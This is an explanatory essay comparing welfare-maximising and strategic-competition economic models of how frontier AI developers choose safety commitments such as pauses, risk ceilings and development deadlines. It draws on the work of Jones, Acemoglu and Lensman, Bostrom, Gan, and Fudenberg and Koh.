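# Can welfare-maximising models represent an AI developer's choice of safety commitments?

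## The question and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, which describes how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. A safety commitment is a promise, usually made in such a framework, to take or refrain from an action under given conditions. Researchers who study AI safety policy with formal models often look for the rule that would be best for society, and they treat the decision-maker as if it wanted that outcome. A company that writes its own framework has rivals and investors and may care only partly about the public, so it may choose its commitments with a different objective. Whether welfare-maximising models can still represent that choice is an open question, and the answer depends on the model's purpose.

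Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise a pause in training if one of its models passes a danger threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe, but it would also delay useful products and give competitors time to catch up. An analyst adds up the benefits to everyone, subtracts the expected harm to everyone, and concludes that the promise raises the total. In the analyst's model, the company therefore makes the promise, but the company's actual directors may base their decision on a different calculation.

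In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January and held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly, and the company had listed its shares eleven days before he announced them. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted the move, and Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading US developers are often only a few months apart. He has also suggested a rule close to the promise in the example. Under this rule, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a defined capability threshold could go no further until there was evidence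 of specific safety properties. An analyst could describe the November delay as a service to the public or as an investment in the company's reputation for safety, and the delay itself is consistent with both descriptions.

### Welfare, planners, developers and equilibrium

A social welfare function gives every possible state of affairs a score that combines how well each person fares in it. If a is a course of action, uᵢ(a) is the benefit to person i and wᵢ is the importance that the function gives to that person, a common form is

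W(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a).

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) uses the same form, with an average in place of the sum, and gives a school as an example. The school has money for extra help before an exit exam and gives it to the students for whom a statistical model predicts it will work. That policy maximises the number of successes but ignores who receives the help and how much each student gains from passing. To use a welfare function, the school must decide how to account for both. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that equal weights are also a value judgement. In the case of AI, whether a pause is judged worthwhile can depend on whether the function includes people in other countries.

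In a welfare-maximising model, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected value of one social welfare function. "Expected" means that the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Usually the decision-maker is a social planner. For Rosenfeld and Xu this is a real or fictitious body that represents society's preferences and sets the weights. In models of AI development the planner has a further power, since it controls everyone's choices. With two developers, whose actions are a₁ and a₂, its problem is

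choose a₁ and a₂ together to maximise E[W(a₁, a₂)].

At a seated concert, for example, anyone who stands up sees better but blocks the view of the people behind. A planner in charge of the whole hall would keep everyone seated. The planner's power has limits, though. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a model of investment in AI capacity, the planner pays the same installation costs as private investors and has no better means of controlling AI agents.

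A strategic developer is an AI company that pursues its own objective and takes account of how rivals and governments will act. Developer 1 has the problem

choose a₁ to maximise U₁(a₁, a₂), given what it expects a₂ to be.

Each member of the concert audience is in this position, free to stand or sit but unable to decide for anyone else. The objective U₁ is often profit. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, each of two firms earns a profit that rises with its own capability, falls with its rival's, and ends for both if disaster strikes. But the definition does not require selfishness, so U₁ may include concern for the public.

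An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The pair (e₁, e₂) is an equilibrium if

U₁(e₁, e₂) ≥ U₁(a₁, e₂) for every a₁,

and the same holds for developer 2. In the concert hall, everyone standing is an equilibrium, because a person who sits down alone sees nothing. Everyone sitting is not, because anyone can get a better view by standing up. An equilibrium need not be bad, though, and there may be more than one. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk both mutual restraint and all-out racing are equilibria. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes to catastrophe, likewise cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome.

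### What a safety framework contains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of the safety framework in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks.

A typical framework is a chain of conditions that starts with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model is near a threshold. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, for example by using a version that does not refuse harmful requests, because a superficial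 test understates the danger. A model that reaches a threshold requires safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) against theft, and others limit what users can get from the model after release. If the safeguards are not ready, the framework's conditions for a pause may apply to release, further development or both. Finally, rules for revision set how often the company reviews the framework and who may change it.

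All twelve frameworks include safeguards on deployment and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Much of what these promises to pause require depends on how one reads words such as "adequate" and "acceptable". METR notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

How far such a promise binds the company depends on whether anyone can enforce the current text and how easily the company can replace it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The current promise therefore has legal force, but a developer can weaken it if it publicly explains why. The European Union's Code of Practice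 for general-purpose AI is stricter on substance. Its signatories commit to proceeding with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, although they define the risk tiers themselves. They must also record how and why they change their frameworks, and give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to each update.

Where no law applies, a promise depends on the company's own governance and on the chance that outsiders will notice a breach. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes raising that chance by giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The company chooses a rule for its future conduct and how hard that rule will be to escape, so an analyst has to model both. A single variable for "pause" or "no pause" leaves out how hard the rule is to escape.

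### Three meanings of "represent"

An analyst may want a model to predict what a developer will choose, to advise the developer on what to choose, or to set a benchmark for others to judge its choice by. A prediction is correct if it matches what the developer later does. Advice is good if following it helps the developer better achieve its own aims, given how others will respond. A benchmark needs a defensible welfare function and an option that someone could carry out, and it can be sound even if no company ever meets it.

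A planner's rule from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how these uses come apart. Two developers compete in a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of deploying it, p the probability that deployment is safe, I the outlay, and D the loss that each developer suffers in a catastrophe. The planner deploys only if

V > (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p.

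The 2 is there because a catastrophe ruins both developers. If, for illustration, p = 0.9, I = 10 and D = 100, the planner waits until V exceeds 33.3. A company that counts only its own ruin leaves out the 2 and deploys once V exceeds 22.2, even if it doesn't fear being overtaken.

The planner's rule is useful as a benchmark because it identifies the range from 22.2 to 33.3 as the region where private and joint interests conflict. The planner here counts only the two developers, and its threshold would be even higher if it also counted the public. The rule correctly predicts a self-interested company's choice only outside that range. At a value of 40 both the planner and the company deploy, and at 15 both wait, so an observer who sees the company wait at 15 learns nothing about its motives.

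Advice is a harder case, because a recommendation that is right for two developers together can be poor guidance for one of them. At a value of 25, the planner would have both wait. But if one waits and the other deploys at the same odds, the one that waits gives up the prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe.

The same caution applies to the investment model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. Under that model's conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises human welfare when it starts from a point where private investors see no gain in changing their investment. This result shows what investors could achieve together. It does not predict that any of them will cut back, or imply that one of them should do so alone. Conversely, a model of pure rivalry can forecast a race accurately but provide no standard for judging the race a mistake.

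### Values, beliefs and control

When a developer departs from the choice that a welfare model recommends, the obvious explanation is that it gives more weight to its own profits, or less to harm to strangers, than the welfare function does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, and the two economists remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the social losses into account. People dispute how much real companies do this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts in the near term and sometimes does not.

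A company that shares the planner's values can still depart from the planner's choice in the same way if it has different beliefs about risk. Suppose a company adopts the planner's objective from the deployment example but puts the probability of safe deployment at 0.97, where the analyst puts it at 0.9. Its threshold falls to about 16.5, below the 22.2 of a company that cares only about itself and shares the analyst's estimate. Anyone who inferred motives from conduct would therefore mistake the public-spirited company for the reckless one. Amodei's position also depends on beliefs about risk. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz regards even Anthropic's safety standards as far from sufficient. The two could disagree about whether to train the next model even if they wanted the same future.

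The third source of mismatch is control. A planner sets everyone's conduct and a developer only its own, so even a company that maximises social welfare has a narrower problem than the planner:

choose a₁ to maximise E[W(a₁, a₂)], given a₂.

A developer that cares about everyone's welfare still controls only its own choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes developers who value safety but accept risks they would rather avoid, because they expect to fall behind if they slow down. Under Amodei's September plan, Anthropic could commit to embedded evaluators on its own, but limits on the pace of progress need other companies, some help from government and eventually agreement between states. A company can still influence rivals that it cannot command. Amodei argues that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, other companies take an interest in that practice. Mowshowitz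 replies that a company at the front also draws the others into a faster race.

There are three positions on how to model a developer's choice of safety commitments. The first models the developer as maximising social welfare. The second models it as pursuing its own payoff in competition with rival companies, so the solution is an equilibrium among them. The third gives the developer an objective that combines the two, with a weight between 0 and 1 on social welfare, called the welfare weight, and the rest on private gain.

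## The case for modelling the choice as welfare maximisation

A board deciding which safety commitments to make needs a standard for judging them. A welfare-maximising model provides one without requiring any estimate of the directors' motives. Modelling a strategic developer requires information about the company's private payoffs, its expectations about its rivals and their expectations about it, little of which outsiders can observe.

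When a company states that its purpose is public benefit, the welfare function may also be its real objective. If its conduct falls short of the welfare-maximising choice in the model, critics can ask it to justify the gap in light of that stated purpose.

### Growth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out a small model of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published as a journal article (2024). In the model, a planner chooses T, the number of years for which a society runs an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

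To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c for ever. There are N people, the planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and u(c) is a person's wellbeing in a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

A further year of use puts every future year of life at risk with probability δ and raises everyone's consumption at rate g. The planner stops when the expected loss equals the gain, which happens at

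v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v(c) at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year. As long as v(c) is below g/δ, running the AI for longer raises expected welfare.

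Suppose the AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10. The planner runs it until people are rich enough for v to climb from 6 to 10. How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 7c − 1. That is 6 today and reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57, after four and a half years of growth. Jones's results for three curvatures are:

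| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on at any of these curvatures. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk estimate therefore cuts the optimal period of use from forty years to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

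In a richer version of the model, the planner either adopts the AI permanently or rejects it, and the whole risk of extinction falls at the moment of adoption. If growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. At γ = 2, even immediate infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling. Halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, makes much more difference. If the AI does this as well as raising growth to 10%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are measured in the same units, so the gain does not shrink as people grow richer.

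The number of people, N, multiplies both the loss and the gain, so it drops out of the condition v(c) = g/δ. An average person who cared only about their own life would therefore choose the same T as the planner. This supports welfare modelling without assuming altruism, because self-interest alone might lead directors to the planner's choice if a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else.

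It might also lead them away from it, because directors' stakes are not average. Suppose the AI made the consumption of a company's owners grow at 20% a year. With γ = 2 and average consumption at the start, they would run it until their consumption had tripled, which takes five and a half years and carries a 5.3% risk. Wealth has the opposite effect. Jones observes that rich people would be less willing to take such gambles. On the same formula, someone who already consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and, at 10% growth, would not switch the AI on at all. The argument from shared danger also applies only to extinction or something near it, because directors could survive a cyberattack or biological attack that killed thousands of other people.

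### Learning, waiting and who counts

Jones's planner knows the risk and decides once. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the planner learns about the risk over time and can adopt the technology in one sector of the economy after another. The new technology may or may not turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to go back. Their example is secondary education, where it might be impossible to withdraw language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Before any disaster, the planner adopts the technology in a sector if

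extra output now > (current rate of disaster) × (chance of no way back) × (value of what would be lost).

Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the danger, so adoption spreads gradually, from the sectors with the least potential damage to those with the most. When damages are large, the planner adopts a faster-growing technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses little of the total value of future output when that output is growing very fast. For a developer, this kind of model supports a commitment to open uses in stages rather than a single decision to release or withhold.

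The philosopher Nick Bostrom changes whose welfare the planner counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, who have on average about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

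(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 97%. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the cutoff would be 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching. Once safety research can reduce x over time, waiting may be worthwhile, though people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is no more than a few years. Very fast safety progress shortens it because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress shortens it because waiting achieves little. For many settings he favours moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That would support a commitment to pause before release and count against one that paused training early.

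The acceptable risk of extinction runs from 1.9% in one of Jones's cases to 97% in one of Bostrom's, although all these planners maximise human welfare. A welfare model needs few assumptions about motives but many about values. To predict with one, an analyst must fix the curvature of utility, the discount rate and the population that counts before looking at what the company does. Otherwise a developer that refuses a 3% risk and one that accepts a 30% risk can both be described as welfare maximisers, and no conduct could show that the model was wrong.

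### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Safety frameworks usually promise to keep risk below some level and seldom weigh survival against consumption. The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is closer to such a promise. In it, one AI lab divides a growing stock of computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and doing safety research. A regulator sets the rule for this division, and the lab follows it.

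The regulator makes two promises. A risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A development deadline caps how many months late any level of capability may arrive. The deadline exists because a lab that slows down too much could lose its lead to a rival, though the model does not include the rival. The regulator must commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research is. It knows only a lower bound on that productivity, and a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds under the rule at every productivity at or above that bound.

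Gan bases his numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at almost every cognitive task. The probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the deadline allows a delay of 12 months.

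The test of whether the regulator can keep both promises is a short calculation:

- Without any protection, the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, at which rate the average wait for a catastrophe is about eleven days. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety research must cut the hazard about 57-fold.
- A 57-fold cut amounts to about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole cut takes at least 17.2 months.
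- The time available is the 18 months of full-speed development plus the 12 months of permitted delay, or 30 months.

These figures assume a productivity that Gan fits to another of the Project's judgements, namely that outside risk assessment backed by a government cap would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. If true productivity is a fraction a of the fitted value, the learning takes 17.2/a months, which fits into 30 months only if a is at least 0.57. A regulator that cannot rule out a lower value of a cannot guarantee both promises under any rule.

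The lab must pass this test to keep both promises, but passing is not enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for development. Gan therefore constructs a policy in which the lab spends 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so research that would have needed half of the lab's computing power at the start needs an eighth by then, and the rest goes to safety research. With this policy, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, whether the lab can keep both is an open question.

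To provide the guarantee, this policy leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. At the fitted productivity, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2%. A policy with seven and a half months of initial learning reduces the loss to 4.1% but leaves a risk of 8%. Gan reports risk and customer value separately, without converting one into the other, so the model does not maximise a single welfare sum. By a strict definition it is not a welfare-maximising model, although its regulator has a planner's control over the lab and pursues public ends.

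Keeping the two measures apart means that people who disagree about how much convenience to give up for safety can still agree on whether a promise is feasible. But the calculation cannot determine whether cutting the risk from 8% to 2% is worth giving up the extra 8.9% of service value. Anyone who chooses between the two policies has to value survival relative to services, and so needs at least part of a welfare function.

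### Choosing a commitment by its worst regret

A developer may have no defensible probabilities for the facts on which a commitment depends, in which case it cannot calculate an expected value. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses another criterion for that case. The regulator again directs one lab, which "has no private objective in the model". The regulator seeks the lowest probability of catastrophe, subject to the 12-month deadline and a limit on customers' losses. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months of full-speed development.

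The regulator must set the shares of computing power before it learns which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The descriptions differ, for example, in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models and whether it also makes models more capable. For each description, a rule's regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the rule an informed regulator would have picked. The regulator chooses the rule whose largest regret across the descriptions is smallest.

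Suppose rule A has a regret of 1 percentage point if safety research is productive and 10 if it is not, while rule B has regrets of 4 and 3. The regulator chooses B because it is at most 4 points worse than an informed choice. The regulator does not need to judge which case is more likely.

In the ten of Gan's 13 cases where safety research does not advance capability, the chosen rule at the 11.5% limit comes within 0.15 points of the informed choice among the rules he compares. If safety research does speed up capability, the regret can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the computing power freed once development is complete. A given safety share then delays development less and harms customers less, so an informed regulator would have chosen more safety research.

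The productivity of safety research determines whether the regulator can keep risk below a ceiling, but it hardly affects the choice of shares in these cases. A lab can keep a promise to devote 15% of its computing power to safety however well the research goes, although the remaining risk will depend on the results. A promise to keep risk below a ceiling may prove impossible to honour. When a company drafting a framework chooses between promising an input and promising an outcome, it is therefore partly choosing who bears the uncertainty. If it promises the input, the public is left with an unknown amount of risk, whereas if it promises the outcome, the company accepts a delay that could last any length of time.

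### A rival as a fixed limit

Both of Gan's models represent the rival by a single number, the 12 months of permitted delay. This makes the problem much easier, because the analyst can look for the best rule for one lab without solving for anyone else's choice. Whether this simplification is sound depends on how the rival behaves.

Let a₁ be the developer's commitment and r(a₁) the rival's response to it. The welfare that results is W(a₁, r(a₁)), and a small change in the commitment alters it by

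∂W/∂a₁ + (∂W/∂a₂) × r′(a₁).

A model with a fixed deadline can capture the first term, which is the direct effect, but it leaves out the product that follows, which is the effect through the rival. If the rival would do the same thing whatever the developer promised, r′(a₁) is zero and the omission makes no difference. This is true of a rival that is already developing as fast as its chips allow and would continue to do so regardless, and of a rival that learns of the commitment too late to act on it.

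An Anthropic filing that Gan cites partly supports the assumption. The company buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments made well before use, so a similar rival could not quickly add to its stock in response to a pause. But according to the same filing, Anthropic can direct this computing power, as a single pool, to research, customers or internal use. A rival could therefore respond by moving chips from customers to research. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, so a lab that raised its research share from 50% to 80% would advance about a quarter faster before any new chips arrived.

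A reaction like this changes the feasibility calculation. If the rival responded to a pause by speeding up and needed only 8 months to catch up, the time available would shrink from 30 months to 26, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.66 of the fitted value. If the rival slowed down too and the safe delay grew to 24 months, the minimum would fall to 0.41. A regulator that had established a lower bound of 0.6 could therefore pass the test with the fixed deadline, fail it against a rival that sped up, and pass easily against one that slowed down. A fixed deadline also implies that delay is harmless to the lead for the first 12 months and forbidden after that, whereas the danger of losing a lead probably grows month by month.

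The 12-month limit comes from an estimate of how long a foreign rival would need to catch up with the leading country. That suits a national regulator with authority over every domestic lab. A company choosing its own framework also has domestic competitors, some only a few months behind, and has no authority over them. Its fixed limit would be shorter, and the competitors behind it would be more likely to respond to its actions.

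Treating the rival's conduct as a fixed number also makes competitor-contingent commitments pointless. These commitments apply only if other developers do the same, or lapse if they do not. With the rival's conduct fixed, the developer cannot change whether the condition holds, so the clause influences no one. To find out whether such a clause would help, an analyst has to let the rival choose, and the results can then be very different. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where labs set their pace in competition, three labs take 18 months to finish a period that would last 69 months under a common rule.

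### What the authors claim for these models

Most of these papers present their models as advice or as a benchmark, and they make few claims about what a company will do. Jones writes that he is not trying to give a sharp answer on whether to shut AI down, and he sets aside how a shutdown could be achieved. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes the work as back-of-the-envelope maths. Bostrom, introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He adds that an all-things-considered judgement about the best timeline would have to include important factors he leaves out.

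Gan states that the paper on ceilings is about what a rule can achieve if the lab follows it, and that compliance is a separate question. A company that doesn't maximise welfare could still use the feasibility test to avoid promising the impossible, and a critic could still use it to show that the company's published promise was empty.

Acemoglu and Lensman solve for the planner's choice and, separately, for the choices of private firms. If firms bear only part of the damage from a disaster, they adopt the technology too fast. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the sectors where it would most harm society may differ from those where it would most harm the firms. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

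## The case for modelling the developer as a competitor

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a dangerous technology too fast because other people bear part of the damage. A developer with rivals has another reason to hurry, because it may lose its lead if it delays by even a month. Economists who model the developer as a competitor therefore explain a safety commitment by what the developer stood to gain or lose against its rivals, given how those rivals would respond.

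*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model that later papers build on. Teams compete to build AI first, each decides once how much care to take, and the value of finishing first can lead them to sacrifice safety. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) summarises it as a study of how the teams' research capability, the enmity between them and their uncertainty about one another affect the chance of disaster. The risk can therefore change when relations between the teams change, even if every team cares about the public as much as before.

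Abraham and her colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that this early model leaves out the players' incentives to invest. In their game, two countries each decide whether to speed up by taking resources away from risk mitigation. Both can get stuck where neither gains by changing course alone, although both would gain by changing together. To apply this reasoning to companies, an analyst has to specify what a company gains by arriving early and what it loses in a catastrophe.

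### The price of one more month

Gan specifies such a payoff in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and derives the condition under which a lab would accept one more month of delay. The development period is the same as in his models of a single lab. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A lab that chooses a larger research share reaches each level of capability sooner but has learned less about safety by then.

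A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps an enterprise worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A lab's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for the time taken) × (Π × chance of winning + B).

Four quantities determine the result:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its value that a payoff loses when it arrives a month later.
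- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs could win, Π/(Π + NB).

Suppose that all the labs are moving at the same pace and one of them considers arriving a month later. Let M be the amount by which an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard on a lab's path, which is the sum of its monthly hazards. When the industry's cumulative hazard falls by 0.01, or 1%, the chance of survival rises by about 1% of its current value. The lab's decision then follows in four steps:

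1. Each lab's path accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by M/N. This raises the expected payoff of all N labs, but the lab that delays counts only its own gain, M/N.
2. The lab receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r.
3. The lab's chance of winning, which was 1/N, falls by κ(N − 1)/N². As a proportion of its expected payoff, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N.
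4. The lab accepts the delay if M/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

M ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, all the labs arrive a month later. The industry's hazard then falls by the full M, and no lab's chance of winning changes. The only loss comes from receiving the payoff later, so the hurdle is r.

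Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With these values, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third when all three are level. The racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the common rule's 0.25%. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. The hazard externality, which is the part of the risk from one lab that falls on the others, adds 0.5. The remaining 7.5 points come from business stealing, the leading lab's gain entirely at its rivals' expense.

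In Gan's calibration, an extra month removes more hazard when labs are moving fast than when they are moving slowly. Labs therefore slow down until M has fallen to their hurdle, and a lower hurdle means a slower pace. Removing each of the two forces in turn gives these results:

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
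| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Such small research shares do not stop progress, because computing power keeps doubling and a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

The importance of business stealing depends on which force the analyst removes first. Removing business stealing first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, which closes only 39% of the gap. The two forces reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed. When Gan starts from a 25% risk at full speed instead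 of 75%, business stealing explains an average of 44% of the gap across the two orders, so the hazard externality matters slightly more.

Adding competitors also raises the hurdle and the research share. With the prize fixed at three times B, the hurdle is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the model's maximum. These figures assume that an extra lab leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged at a given research share. If each new lab adds its own hazard, the others may slow down when it enters, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

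Publishing research would also change the incentives. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would affect every lab's timing and hazard equally. The hurdle would then be r, as it is under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how real labs behave. The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan set the racing share at 50% and chose κ so that racing labs would pick it. The 8.3% therefore shows how strong the rewards for speed would have to be to explain that pace. If the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or its risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium.

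The common rule also differs from a social planner's rule because it maximises only the labs' joint payoff. A planner would count the harm that a catastrophe does to everyone else, including deaths, which would favour more delay, and the benefits that customers forgo while they wait, which would favour less. The welfare-maximising delay could therefore be shorter or longer than 69 months. The gap between 18 and 69 months measures how far competition takes the labs from their own collective interest.

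### When self-interest leads to restraint

The labs in Gan's model choose their research shares once and keep them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other, and under some conditions they hold back even though they have no concern for the public.

The model has two firms, each with a level of capability, and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while the threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Disaster is a risk only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk can grow with the distance above it. Pausing there does not end the danger until the threshold catches up. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α > β.

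Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they keep racing. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

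Let h be the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the true, changing hazard. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on where h lies:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
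- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold, by 1 − g. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so below the lower cutoff the hazard is too small to outweigh this shared gain. A leader that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Above the upper cutoff, avoiding the hazard even briefly is worth giving up that growth, so a leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

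In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and h is 0.9. For two firms that are level at the threshold, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each and permanent racing 0.345, measured in units of current profit. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races does slightly better by racing immediately (0.345) than by pacing until the rival catches up (0.340). The firms have the same objectives in the pacing and racing equilibria, and only their expectations about each other differ.

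An analyst who knows the firms' payoffs exactly still cannot predict what they will do in this middle region, so a competitive model may need evidence about the firms' expectations as well as their motives. In the high-risk region, the profit motive alone can lead firms to hold back, which an observer might mistake for public spirit. The starting point matters there too. A leader far above the threshold may keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

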